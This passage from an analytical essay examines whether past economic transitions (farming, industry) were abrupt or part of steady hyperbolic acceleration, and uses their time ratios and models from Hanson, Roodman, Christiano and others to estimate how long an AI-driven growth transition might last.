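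Hanson proposed another test in *Testing My Growth Model*, a later post on Overcoming Bias. He wrote that his model predicts that growth accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming reached nearly full speed about 5,000 years ago, much as it did between 1600 and 1900. Some scholars instead think human behaviour went through a revolution about 50,000 years ago. To support his model's prediction, Hanson cited reports that hunters in South Africa seem to have made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than researchers had thought, and that a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan contained many artefacts typical of much later sites.

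This prediction comes from his broader hypothesis that all transitions are similarly smooth relative to the old mode's doubling time, not from the curve he fitted in 2000. The 300 years from 1600 to 1900 are a third of a farming doubling time, and 95,000 years are about four-tenths of a foraging one. On the fitted curve, farming's contribution to growth was negligible until about 10,000 years ago, when growth reached twice the foraging rate. The fitted exponents conflict with the hypothesis, since farming's is 25 times industry's. Giving farming the same exponent as industry would stretch its transition from 2,400 years to about 62,000.

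So the archaeology, if it supports anything, supports equal smoothness over the fitted curve. The support is weak because spear points and early settlements are evidence of what people could do, while the model describes how fast output grew. A population can have sophisticated tools for a very long time without growing any faster.

### How much a good fit proves

The sum of exponentials has an average error of 1.8 per cent and the CES curve 1.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best hyperbola Hanson tried. These percentages can hardly be typical errors in output. A curve that doubles every 909 years grows 2.1-fold in a millennium, but DeLong's population figures grow 3.4-fold in the last millennium BCE, so the curve must be wrong by at least a quarter at one end of that millennium or the other. The percentages probably refer to the logarithm of output, where a small percentage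 error can correspond to a large error in output itself.

In a comment under Garfinkel's review, Roodman observed that Hanson's paper, like nearly all the research on the subject, never defines a measure of how well a curve fits. Any curve fits any data if the analyst allows for errors without making assumptions about them. Standard methods assume that each error is independent of the next, so a run of errors in the same direction suggests that the curve has the wrong shape.

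Hanson reported that his main errors seem to come from fluctuations lasting roughly 500 to 1,500 years, so his fitted curves tend to miss neighbouring data points in the same direction. The farming era contains only about 4 to 13 such fluctuations, so it provides far fewer independent observations than data points. The CES curve's total squared error is 8.5 per cent smaller than the sum's, which is too small a difference to choose between them.

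Christiano objects to the number of free parameters in Hanson's curves, which have eight, while a deterministic hyperbolic curve has three that set its scale, its growth response and the date at which it becomes infinite. In his comment under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano argued that a model with twice as many parameters should fit much better even if it is wrong. An analyst who initially thinks the two kinds of model are equally likely must spread the probability of separate modes over many more possible parameter settings, so each setting starts with a lower probability. He also said that three plain exponentials fit the data after 1500 terribly, which agrees with Hanson's finding that he needed a fourth term.

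The objection is strongest where there is the least data to constrain the parameters. The hunting era has two parameters, its size and its growth rate, and the two data points before 10,000 BCE barely test them. To fit the industrial era, Hanson needed either a fourth term with no historical interpretation or an exponent far below 1. Either addition lets an abrupt curve follow a gradual acceleration, so a good fit to the last three centuries doesn't show that the acceleration was a separate event.

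Garfinkel replied that a real change from farming to industrial societies need not look like the sum of two exponentials, especially in world totals, because industry spread so unevenly between countries. If so, a poor fit after 1500 is evidence against Hanson's formula but not against separate growth modes. Another commenter found the argument from parameters only mildly compelling, since knowledge of similar systems could easily outweigh a difference in complexity.

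Garfinkel's answer preserves the idea of growth modes but removes the reason to trust the fitted exponents. If the path between two modes can take almost any shape, the exponent a only describes the path in one dataset. The farming and industrial growth rates are more reliable, since both models put farming's doubling time between 850 and 950 years. The better time ratio for industry from these fits is the 0.31 from the sum of exponentials, which agrees with the direct measurement and has held up better since 2000.

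## Testing for an abrupt change against steady acceleration

An economy whose growth is always speeding up will eventually go from slow to fast growth without any break in the pattern. So a transition is sharp only if growth sped up more than the existing pattern implies. The growth response of the industrial transition is about 0.75 when measured directly, compared with 0.55 on Roodman's long-run curve. Whether that gap shows an abrupt change depends on the curve used for comparison.

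### Growth that speeds itself up

In hyperbolic growth the growth rate is proportional to output^B, so each doubling of output multiplies the rate by 2^B. If B is 1 and the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500, then 250, then 125, and the total never exceeds 2,000 years however many doublings follow. If B is 0.55, the limit is about 3,200 years.

If the curve is taken literally, output becomes infinite on a definite date, and the time left until then is 1 ÷ (B × the current growth rate). In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to 2,000 years of population estimates and announced, evidently as a joke, that the number of people would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. World population growth instead peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, according to Roodman's essay for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient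 Giving).

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave a reason why growth might rise with population size. One person's use of an idea doesn't stop anyone else from using it, so an invention takes the same resources to develop whether a thousand people benefit or a billion. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large improves its technology twice as fast.

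He combined this with the Malthusian assumption that technology limits population. Let A be the level of technology, p the population and α a number below 1. If the amount of land is fixed,

output = A × p^α, and income per person = A ÷ p^(1−α).

When technology improves, income rises above subsistence, and population grows until income has fallen back. If α is two-thirds, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people. Population's growth rate is therefore proportional to technology's growth rate, which is proportional to the level of population, so B is 1. Since income stays at subsistence, the same holds for output.

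B is 1 in the simplest version of the model. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, Kremer shows that B falls to α, or about two-thirds. Allowing for capital can raise B to about 0.9. Roodman reports that Kremer's own estimate, from population figures up to 1960, was 1.22, with a standard error of 0.112.

Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another, and found that those that started with more people had faster growth in technology and population. This is better evidence for his mechanism than the fit to world totals, because a series of separate growth modes would not predict it. But the mechanism alone does not explain why population growth levelled off in the last few decades, so Kremer adds the assumption that income rises slowly above subsistence and that people have fewer children at high incomes.

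Roodman extends the argument from people to every input that investment can increase. He imagines an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology. If it invests enough to double all four within a generation, output quadruples, because doubling the first three doubles output and doubling technology doubles it again. Investment is then four times as large, which triples every input in the next generation and multiplies output by nine. Growth in the standard textbook model settles at a steady rate only because technology and labour are assumed to grow at a fixed rate, whatever the economy invests. Roodman concludes that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than the constant growth of rich countries over the last two centuries.

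### How many doublings a speed-up needs

On a hyperbolic curve, the number of times output must double to produce a given speed-up is

doublings needed = log₂ (speed-up) ÷ B.

A 60-fold speed-up is 5.9 doublings of the growth rate, so under steady acceleration it takes about 6 doublings of output if B is 1 and about 11 if B is 0.55. A transition that takes fewer doublings of output is sharper than steady acceleration predicts.

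Those 11 doublings are not directly comparable with the 3.8 measured for industry between 1700 and 1950, because the 3.8 covers only the stretch from 10 to 90 per cent of the rise in growth, during which the growth rate rose about 7.5-fold. The table uses comparable figures. For farming, these are based on an assumed 5,000-year transition in which growth rose in a straight line to one doubling every 900 years.

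| Transition | Output doublings measured | Needed if B = 1 | Needed if B = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry, Maddison's figures | 3.8 | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| Industry, Hanson's sum of exponentials | 6.3 | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| Farming, foragers doubling every 230,000 years | 2.8 | 8.0 | 14.5 |
| Farming, foragers doubling every 23,000 years | 2.9 | 4.7 | 8.5 |
| Farming, foragers doubling every 1,700 years | 4.2 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

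By Maddison's figures, the industrial transition was somewhat sharper than Roodman's curve and somewhat gentler than Kremer's. With DeLong's allowance for new kinds of goods, which Hanson's series includes, it was gentler than both. The farming transition was far sharper than either curve, unless forager populations were already growing at the rate estimated from radiocarbon dates.

### Roodman's random histories

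We can't judge from a smooth curve how large a departure from it would be surprising, because the curve leaves out random events such as plagues and wars. Roodman's 2020 model includes them. At every instant, output grows by an amount that depends on its size, gains or loses a constant percentage, and receives a random shock. The shocks affect later growth, so a bad century delays the growth that follows.

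Roodman objects that Kremer's method treats the error in each growth rate as equally variable however long the interval, although the first two figures in the series are 5,000 years apart and the last two only nine. He estimated his own model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed figures most probable, and got 0.55 for B. To check the method, he simulated 10,000 histories and tried to recover the B that had generated them. His estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for Kremer's method. The check assumes that the model is right, so it shows that the estimate is precise if growth really was hyperbolic.

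The model ties the size of the shocks to its other terms to simplify the mathematics, and Roodman warns that this may misstate how random history was. Of twenty simulated histories that start from the actual output of 10,000 BCE, one explodes by 3000 BCE and others have not exploded by 5000 CE.

The actual series stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated ones. Roodman calls the model the best statistical description of world economic history he has seen. But he fitted its parameters to that same series, so the series staying near the middle is weak evidence for the model.

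In his other, more demanding test, he refitted the model to the figures up to 1700, simulated many paths from there to 1820, and calculated where actual output ranked among them. He then did the same for other dates between 1600 and 2019, each time using only the earlier figures. If the model were right, the 14 percentiles would be spread evenly from 0 to 100, with no link between one and the next.

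Output in 1820, at $741 billion, was at the 95th percentile of what Roodman's model predicted from earlier data. The results for 1870 and 1913 are also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used to predict them included the jump in 1820. If the model were right and the 14 results were independent, there would be only about a 1 per cent chance of three in a row that high. All four results since 1990 are low. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that his model can't fully account for an event as large and sudden as the Industrial Revolution.

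The results are low because the model's median date for infinite output is 2047, 28 years after the series ended. On a smooth curve with B at 0.55, that date would have required growth of about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019, roughly twice the actual rate.

We would expect a run of high results followed by a run of low ones if growth had jumped to a new level and stayed there. We would also expect this pattern if shocks to growth lasted for generations, which the model rules out by assumption. So the test is evidence against this version of steady acceleration, but it doesn't show that separate growth modes are the right replacement.

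### The industrial era on a trend line

AI Impacts reached a different conclusion. On a plot of doubling time against output, both on logarithmic scales, hyperbolic growth is a straight line that falls with slope B, a growth mode is a flat stretch, and a transition between modes is a steep drop. *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) reports that the Industrial Revolution appears "almost perfectly on trend" on such a plot. AI Impacts calls the analysis very crude and says the group has no considered view.

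Maddison's totals allow a similar check. The table assigns each period a midpoint output (the geometric mean of its first and last figures) and gives the growth response measured from the previous period.

| Period | Output in the middle (billions of 1990 dollars) | Growth a year | Growth response since the previous period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 170 | 0.145% | |
| 1500–1700 | 300 | 0.20% | 0.6 |
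| 1700–1820 | 510 | 0.52% | 1.8 |
| 1820–1870 | 880 | 0.94% | 1.1 |
| 1870–1913 | 1,740 | 2.09% | 1.2 |
| 1913–1950 | 3,800 | 1.81% | −0.2 |
| 1950–2008 | 16,500 | 3.89% | 0.5 |

Between the first period and the last, the growth rate doubled 4.7 times while output doubled 6.6 times, an average response of 0.7. The response was above 1 in every step from 1700 to 1913, and below the average before and since. Roodman's model also gives growth in these two centuries a low probability. Still, one straight line through all seven points looks reasonable, which may be what AI Impacts saw. Part of the 1.8 response comes from Maddison's doubtful Chinese figures, though the next two steps don't depend on them much.

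Large errors can also look small on a logarithmic graph. Roodman's essay draws a straight line through world output since 10,000 BCE and gives two points on it, about $500 trillion ten years before 2047 and $30.7 quadrillion one year before. Extended backwards, that line passes through about $37 billion in the year 1 and $1.9 trillion in 1820. Maddison's figure for the year 1 is about $100 billion, and Roodman's for 1820 is $741 billion. By these figures, output grew about sevenfold over those 18 centuries, whereas the line implies about fiftyfold growth. Christiano thought the ancient figure could quite possibly be off by a factor of two, but that would not explain the difference. The farming economy seems to have grown more steadily than the line allows, with output catching up to the line after industry arrived.

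Nielsen (2016) takes an extreme gradualist view in *Puzzling properties of the historical growth rate of income per capita explained*. He fits a single hyperbola with B equal to 1 to Maddison's world output totals and claims that there was no take-off and that the Industrial Revolution did not change the path of growth. His curve is within about 11 per cent of Maddison's figures for 1500, 1700, 1820 and 1870, but by 1913 it is more than a third too low, and his published parameters make output infinite in 1979. Even for population, Nielsen needs two hyperbolas, a faster one up to about 500 BCE and a slower one from about 500 CE. A smooth total is also little evidence about causes, since a new source of growth that spreads slowly between countries would produce one too.

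### Christiano's four-to-one rule

Takeoff is the period in which advanced AI goes from having little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by calendar time, with slow ones lasting decades or centuries and fast ones minutes to days. Christiano used the economy's own pace, calling a takeoff slow if a four-year doubling of world output comes before the first one-year doubling. He expected the same pattern at other scales, with an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling, and so on.

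On a hyperbolic curve with growth response B, each doubling takes 2^B times as long as the next. A doubling that takes n years therefore follows one that took n × 2^B years, which exceeds the rule's threshold of 4n only if B is above 2. The rule identifies only very abrupt changes, because it classes as gradual any steady acceleration with a response up to 2, far higher than either Kremer or Roodman estimated.

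AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied the rule to all of recorded and estimated history. It used world output figures from Wikipedia, most of which come from DeLong. For each date, it calculated how long output had taken to double and checked whether any earlier doubling had taken at most four times as long.

AI Impacts found two exceptions. Output doubled in the 1,000 years from 4000 to 3000 BCE, but had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. It also doubled in the 6,000 years from 10,000 to 4000 BCE, with no record of an earlier doubling in 24,000 years or less. AI Impacts is less certain of the second exception because the figures are sparse. Output had previously taken 15,000 years to rise by $0.6 billion. Even at that most recent pace, the $1.8 billion rise needed for a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years.

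The rule came close to failing once. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before 1300. The rule still held because output had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200. AI Impacts thought this was a different kind of case, because output had fallen between 1100 and 1300.

The industrial transition never breaks the rule, so by this test it was gradual, unlike the farming transition. Interpolating Maddison's totals gives doublings that ended in about 1500, 1755, 1858, 1898, 1934, 1958 and 1973, and took 480, 255, 102, 40, 36, 25 and 14 years respectively. The doubling time fell most sharply from 255 to 102 years and from 102 to 40, each time by a factor of about 2.5.

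The result depends partly on the threshold. If the rule allowed a factor of only two, industry would fail it twice, while a steady acceleration with B equal to 1 would just pass. Industry would fail this stricter rule in the same period in which the growth response was above 1.

The farming result is more fragile than it looks. The earlier exception, from 10,000 to 4000 BCE, passes the threshold by a factor of almost two. The later one compares 6,000 years with 1,000, and would disappear if the doubling after 4000 BCE had taken 1,500 years. The result also rests on population guesses that other scholars dispute. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth* has population growing at a constant rate from 10,000 to 3000 BCE, which would leave no exception at 4000 BCE and move any abrupt change back to the start of farming or before. A May 2020 note on the page warns that the group's spreadsheet was wrong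 at the time, so anyone who repeats the calculation should rebuild it from the data.

### Distinct phases or noise

In two long online discussions, Garfinkel, Christiano and the researcher Ege Erdil argued over how to interpret this record. All three accept that the data are poor, but they disagree about what to believe until better data exist.

Garfinkel leans towards a phase change, a fairly short transition from a slow-growing kind of economy to a fast-growing one, though he rates noisy hyperbolic growth about equally plausible. Most prominent economic historians he has read give a similar account. Joel Mokyr, for example, argues that earlier inventions changed an industry but led to little further progress, while those made after 1760 started a self-sustaining stream of inventions.

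His other arguments are about where growth sped up and what had held it back. If scale drives growth, it is strange that the Industrial Revolution began in Britain and not in China, which had around 30 times as many people but, by most accounts, hardly any technical progress at the time. South Korea has grown perhaps ten times as fast as North Korea for much of its history, and their sizes don't explain the difference, so something other than scale can hold an economy back for decades. All pre-industrial economies may have faced such barriers. They got nearly all their energy from plants, by eating them, feeding them to animals or burning them, and they grew mostly by clearing land and adopting new crops.

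Christiano thinks that growth accelerated continuously, with a lot of noise, and that people later drew boundaries around the fast periods and called them revolutions. He objects to the extra parameters that separate modes need, and he argues that Garfinkel's list of differences counts against Garfinkel's own view. If many separate things held growth back, they should have changed at different times, and the total would have changed smoothly unless something made them all change together.

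Garfinkel replied that they did change together, within a few centuries, whether or not anyone can say why. As an example of how one change might have caused the next, he gave the economic historian Robert Allen's account, in which trade raised English wages, high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines profitable, and the machines then sustained growth. Christiano answered that growth had already sped up before the supposed tipping point, and that this acceleration was most of what he wanted to predict. The measurements support him on this, since the world growth rate more than doubled between 1500–1700 and 1700–1820, before coal mattered much.

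He was more willing to see farming as a real break. Farming is a single change that could plausibly raise growth by itself, whereas industry is a bundle of changes. The doubling counts and the four-to-one rule support the same conclusion.

Erdil was at first the firmest defender of distinct phases. He pointed out that income per person in Britain and the United States had grown at a nearly constant rate for two centuries, which would have to be a coincidence if growth were hyperbolic. He also argued that Roodman's predictions, which are too low after 1820 and too high after 1990, are wrong in the way a hyperbolic model's would be if growth had really moved from one steady rate to another.

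Christiano disputed that the growth rate was constant. British income per person was about £2,300 in 1800, £4,900 in 1900 and £24,400 in 2000, so it grew more than twice as fast in the second century as in the first. He accepted that hyperbolic models have trouble with the slowdown since 1960, as Hanson's curve does, and that their errors tend to go in the same direction for several periods in a row.

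The estimates of English output did more to change Erdil's mind. He had relied on a clear break in British income per person in the mid-seventeenth century, but the figures for total output that Christiano cited against him have no such break. Erdil accepted that the English Civil War might have produced the break in income per person, that the new figures favoured a smoother model, and that the picture was less clear than he had thought. He still did not trust a hyperbolic model to forecast the next 50 or 100 years.

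### Evidence that would separate the two views

The two views differ most about the middle of the farming era. In the population table that Kremer used, world population rose from 7 million in 4000 BCE to 170 million in the year 1, or 4.6 doublings. Under steady acceleration, the growth rate should have risen almost sixfold over that period if B were 0.55, and about 24-fold if B were 1. If farming was a growth mode, the rate should have stayed the same. In the table, the rate was 0.07 per cent a year in the millennium after 4000 BCE and 0.06 per cent in the two centuries after the year 1, with rates of up to 0.14 per cent in between.

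Garfinkel ran the corresponding regression on population up to 1700 and got a range for B of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. The range includes zero, the value for exponential growth, and its upper end is just below Roodman's estimate. He gave the result little weight because the data are so bad. A reliable estimate of world population in the year 1 would be more useful than another model.

Regional evidence could also help if archaeologists dated the causes of growth separately from the growth itself. The radiocarbon studies that Garfinkel reviewed often link a surge in population to the start of intensive agriculture. Christiano suspected that researchers had dated intensive agriculture by the surge itself, since people in many of the regions had farmed earlier without one. Garfinkel didn't know whether they had. Archaeologists could test the link by dating intensive agriculture from tools, fields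 or seeds before anyone looked at the population curve.

Christiano suggested two tests that need no new data. The first is to simulate ten histories with Roodman's model and fit a sum of exponentials to each. He expected the simulated histories to look as much like a series of modes as the real one does. If he is right, the good fit of Hanson's curves is not evidence for modes. Erdil thought this test was worth doing. The second is to refit both kinds of model every hundred years, use each to forecast the next hundred, and add up how much probability each gave to what happened. Christiano guessed that the hyperbolic model would do better.

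Erdil preferred to score the models on how well they predict whether output will next grow more than eightfold in the time it most recently took to double. Output would double again in that time under a constant growth rate and roughly triple on a smooth curve with B at 0.55, so an eightfold rise marks a break from both. By Maddison's figures, output took about 480 years to double before 1500 and grew 64-fold in the 473 years after. Erdil counted two such cases in history, the farming and industrial transitions. Christiano counted at most one, because he had little faith in the figures for early farming, and he doubted that so few cases could decide between the models.

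Future growth data will only slowly distinguish an abrupt change from steady acceleration. If B is 0.55, growth should rise from about 3.4 per cent a year to about 5 per cent by the time output next doubles, in less than 20 years. Constant growth would be evidence against the hyperbolic curve, as growth since 1960 already is. A sudden acceleration would be harder to interpret, because a new growth mode would at first look much like a hyperbolic economy returning to its trend.

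## Turning the past ratios into a duration for an AI-driven transition

To forecast how long an AI-driven transition would last, an analyst converts the latest growth rate of world output to a doubling time and multiplies it by the time ratio of a past transition. The forecast assumes that both transitions last equally long relative to the doubling time of the economy before them.

### The conversion

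The choice of growth rate makes little difference to the estimated duration. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) forecast world growth of 3.0 per cent for 2026. In October the IMF raised this to 3.1 per cent, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), which reports growth of 3.5 per cent for 2025. The three rates correspond to doubling times of 23.1, 22.4 and 19.8 years. Multiplying these by 0.28, the ratio for the industrial transition in Maddison's figures, gives transitions of 6.5, 6.3 and 5.5 years.

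The IMF's October *World Economic Outlook* (2026) also has a version of the forecast that weights countries at market exchange rates. The headline version weights them by purchasing power, as Maddison's international dollars do, so it is more comparable with ratios from his data.

The table uses the round figure of 3 per cent, or 23 years.

| Past transition | Time ratio | Length of a transition today |
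|---|---|---|
| Farming, Hanson's CES curve | 0.011 | 3 months |
| Farming, 5,000 years, foragers doubling every 230,000 years | 0.02 | 6 months |
| Farming, 5,000 years, foragers doubling every 23,000 years | 0.22 | 5 years |
| Industry, world, lowest plausible ratio | 0.2 | 5 years |
| Industry, world, 1700–1950 | 0.28 | 6.5 years |
| Industry, world, Hanson's CES curve | 0.47 | 11 years |
| Industry, Britain, 1630–1815 | 1.5 | 35 years |
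| Farming, 5,000 years, foragers doubling every 1,700 years | 2.9 | 67 years |

The farming rows range from three months to 67 years because nobody knows how fast forager populations grew. The world ratios for industry give a narrower range of 5 to 11 years, and the 11-year figure comes from a curve that does not fit growth since 2000. If the next transition resembles the worldwide industrial one, the best single estimate from the past ratios is about six years.

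The British row mixes two territories because it multiplies Britain's ratio of 1.5 by the doubling time of a leading economy today. The IMF expects the United States to grow by 2.3 per cent a year in 2026 and 2027. At that rate output doubles in 30 years, which gives a transition of 45 years. For China, Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026) reports a growth forecast of 4 per cent for 2027, which gives a transition of 26 years.

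Multiplying by a past ratio also assumes that AI would speed growth up about as much as industry did, roughly 40-fold. With a smaller speed-up, the same kind of transition takes longer relative to the old doubling time. Maddison's figures, together with growth since 2000, imply a CES exponent of about 0.5 for industry. With that exponent and a tenfold speed-up, the time ratio is 6.34 ÷ (0.5 × 9) = 1.4, or about 33 years. The six-year figure is therefore too short if AI raises world growth to 30 per cent a year and no further.

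The six years also leave out the early part of the transition, because they run from the 10 per cent mark of the rise in growth to the 90 per cent mark. If growth went from 3 to 120 per cent a year, a 40-fold speed-up, the world economy would already be growing by about 15 per cent a year at the 10 per cent mark. People would notice the change well before then. On the logistic path that the CES formula produces, growth rises half a percentage point above its old rate almost five years before the 10 per cent mark. The transition would last about 11 years from that point to the 90 per cent mark.

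### If growth accelerates steadily instead

There may be no separate growth modes, in which case no past ratio applies. Roodman's curve then gives a different kind of answer. On a hyperbolic curve, the growth rate g itself grows at the rate B × g, so 1 ÷ g falls by B every year. The time needed to go from one growth rate to a higher one is therefore

years = (1 ÷ old rate − 1 ÷ new rate) ÷ B.

Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* defines explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30 per cent a year. Going from 3 to 30 per cent with B at 0.55 takes

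(33.3 − 3.3) ÷ 0.55 = 0.9 ÷ (0.55 × 0.03) ≈ 55 years.

Output would double six times during the transition. The first doubling of the growth rate, from 3 to 6 per cent, would take 30 of the 55 years. If B were 1, as in Kremer's simplest model, the transition would take 30 years.

The 55 years cover the entire rise, whereas most of the ratios for industry cover only the part from 10 to 90 per cent of the way up. For a rise from 3 to 30 per cent, that part runs from 5.7 to 27.3 per cent and takes 25 years on Roodman's curve, or 1.1 doubling times at today's rate. Steady acceleration therefore takes about four times as long as a repeat of the industrial transition, but about as long as a tenfold speed-up with industry's exponent.

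The calculation assumes that growth is about to start rising along the curve. Coefficient Giving finds no sign of this, because output per person in the most advanced economies has grown at about 2 per cent a year since 1900 and appears to have slowed recently. Growth would first have to return to the pattern it followed until around 1960, so 55 years is better read as a minimum for B = 0.55 than as a central estimate.

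### Hanson's forecasts

Hanson has forecast the next growth mode several times since 1998. He assumed that the next speed-up would resemble the earlier ones, divided the current doubling time by each earlier speed-up, and got these results.

| Date | Doubling time of the industrial mode | Forecast doubling time of the next mode |
|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | 15 years | one month to four years |
| May 2000, sum of exponentials | 15 years | 18 days to four years |
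| May 2000, CES curve | 6.3 years | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| 2004 | about 6 years | 7 to 16 days |
| 2008 | 15 years | a week to a month |

The first row comes from Hanson's mailing-list post *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), in which he expected the new mode within about 50 years. In the 2000 paper, the sum of exponentials has four past speed-ups, ranging from less than fourfold to almost 300-fold. The CES curve has only three, all between about 150-fold and 240-fold. Hanson called the estimate from this curve remarkably precise, but the precision comes from the form of the curve. The sum of exponentials, which has forecast growth since 2000 better, leaves the next doubling time uncertain by a factor of about 80.

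Hanson simulated a transition to a new growth mode in the 2000 paper. The new mode had a doubling time of 2.3 weeks and the same CES exponent as industry, 0.094, and it first noticeably affected growth in 2041. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than it had between 2 million BCE and 2040. The 10 and 90 per cent marks of this transition are three years apart under the CES formula, which is 0.47 of industry's 6.3-year doubling time.

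That length depends on the new mode being extremely fast. If the new mode doubled output every six months and the exponent stayed the same, the marks would be about 37 years apart. Hanson's six-year upheaval therefore depends on two of the less reliable numbers in his fit, the low exponent and the 6.3-year doubling time from which he derived the new mode's 2.3-week doubling time.

*The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (Hanson, 2004) describes a similar transition year by year. World output grows by 6 per cent a year in 2039 and 2040, with typical fluctuations of half a percentage point. The growth rate rises by no more than such a fluctuation in 2041. It then reaches 8 per cent in 2042, 14 per cent in 2043, 50 per cent in 2044, 150 per cent in 2045 and 500 per cent in 2046.

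These numbers fit his curve. Early in a CES transition, the extra growth multiplies each year by e^(a(g₂ − g₁)), about 4.3 for his parameters. In the essay, growth exceeds 6 per cent by half a percentage point, then by 2, 8 and 44 points in successive years. The opening of the 2000 simulation fits less well, because the growth rate is less than 0.4 per cent above its old level in 2040 and 6 per cent above it in 2041, a fifteenfold increase in the excess in one year. The 2004 path is the better one to use. Starting it at today's 3 per cent instead of 6 would hardly change it, because the new mode soon accounts for nearly all the growth.

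The best-known version of the forecast, in a 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, is that the economy would begin doubling every year within three years of a noticeable departure from its usual growth, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that. Two parts of the article's arithmetic need checking.

The first is the new doubling time. The article starts from an economy that doubles every 15 years, speeds it up between 60-fold and 250-fold, and gets "a week to a month". But dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives three months and three weeks. The article's range follows only from the fitted doubling time of 6.3 years, which gives 38 days and 9 days, but the article doesn't mention that figure. Starting from today's doubling time of 23 years, the same speed-ups give about four and a half months and five weeks.

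The second is the million-fold rise, which is 20 doublings. An economy that doubled every three months would complete only eight doublings in two years, a 256-fold rise, even if it grew at full speed throughout. The forecast holds only if the new mode is close to the fast end of his range. With a doubling time of 2.3 weeks and industry's exponent, the million-fold rise takes almost three years from the point of annual doubling. Fitting it into two years requires a doubling time of about ten days.

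The first half of the forecast holds up better. In the 2004 path, growth is visibly unusual in 2042, and output more than doubles in 2045, three years later. But this timing also depends on a new growth mode in which output doubles every couple of weeks. The date is even less certain. His two models of 2000 gave possible dates for the next transition from 1963 to 2162, depending on which earlier mode he used as a guide.

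### How much warning there would be

In a 2022 essay, Erdil drew a more modest inference from the same history. Past cases suggest that a transition can be seen coming less than half a doubling time ahead. World output doubles about every 20 years, so he expected no sign of the next transition until it was less than a decade away. Normal growth figures would then be almost no evidence about whether a transition will happen this century.

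His bound agrees with the 11 years between the first half-point departure and the 90 per cent mark, which is about half of a 23-year doubling time. The bound holds for the world as a whole, but Britain's transition took much longer relative to its own doubling time, and a steadily accelerating transition would too. It also applies to an observer who looks only at total output, and someone who knew which part of the economy to watch might see the change sooner.

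Erdil also estimated how likely a transition is. He assumed that the number of doublings in a growth mode follows an exponential distribution, so the chance of the mode ending is the same in every doubling. He estimated that chance at roughly 10 per cent, using the 8.9 doublings of the foraging mode, the 7.5 of the farming mode and the roughly ten that industry had already lasted. This gives a median of about seven more doublings, or about 160 years at 23 years per doubling.

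He put the chance of a transition within two doublings at 14 per cent. He calculated that raising this to 50 per cent would take evidence six times as likely if the transition was near as if it wasn't. He thought AI had not yet supplied evidence that strong. That judgement is more than four years old, so the 14 per cent is now more useful as a starting point to update than as a forecast. He gave a 65 per cent chance that AI would be the cause if a transition came within the next hundred years.

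Christiano's forecasts are about how sharp the transition will be, not when it will happen. He has said that when he wrote *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano 2018), he put the probability of a fast takeoff at 30 per cent, meaning a one-year doubling of world output with no four-year doubling before it. He repeated that figure in an online debate with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in late 2021, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 blog post about the debate, reports it as about one in three. Around 2023 he raised it to between 40 and 50 per cent.

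The increase is less dramatic than it looks. By then, Christiano put nearly all of the probability on worlds close to the boundary, and less than 10 per cent on the abrupt leaps that some of his opponents expected. He had chosen the four-to-one threshold to exceed any historical precedent, but in the 2021 debate he accepted that it did not, after someone pointed out AI Impacts' finding that farming had crossed it. His odds can therefore be read roughly as the chance that an AI-driven transition would resemble the farming transition more than the industrial one.

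He used a simple model to explain why the odds are so close to even. In the model, AI can do everything people do, so total output is the sum of AI and human output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 100 to 300 per cent of human output, because the total then goes from 2 to 4 times human output. Four years before that doubling began, AI produced only 1/81 of what people did, so the total rose from about 1.01 to 2 times human output over those four years. With a little growth in human output as well, the total more than doubled, so the takeoff narrowly counts as slow.

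If AI's output quadruples every year, the one-year doubling of total output starts when AI produces half as much as people. Total output has then risen by only about 50 per cent over the previous four years, plus any growth in people's output, so the takeoff is fast. In this model, the takeoff is fast if AI's output grows more than threefold a year and slow if it grows less. Christiano thought it was growing faster than that around 2023. He also expected AI and people to make each other more productive for a while, which would slow the takeoff, but one reply to him argued that the effect would be too small to matter.

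### What would mark the start

Hanson's account of growth modes suggests that a new mode should exist on a small scale long before it affects total growth, and should already be growing at about the rate the whole economy will later reach. The growth of scientific journals may have been an early sign of this kind for industry. Erdil adds the condition that the sector's fast growth could plausibly continue until it takes over the economy. In 2022 he thought AI research was the only serious candidate. But he pointed out that nobody in 1400 could have identified industry this way, because it wasn't growing faster than anything else.

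AI companies now meet the first condition. OpenAI's annualised revenue, the latest month's revenue projected over a year, rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). That is a doubling about every seven months. The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026) reported the next doubling, to more than $40 billion, in August. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) cited one unnamed source who put the annualised revenue of OpenAI's rival Anthropic above $65 billion at the end of July.

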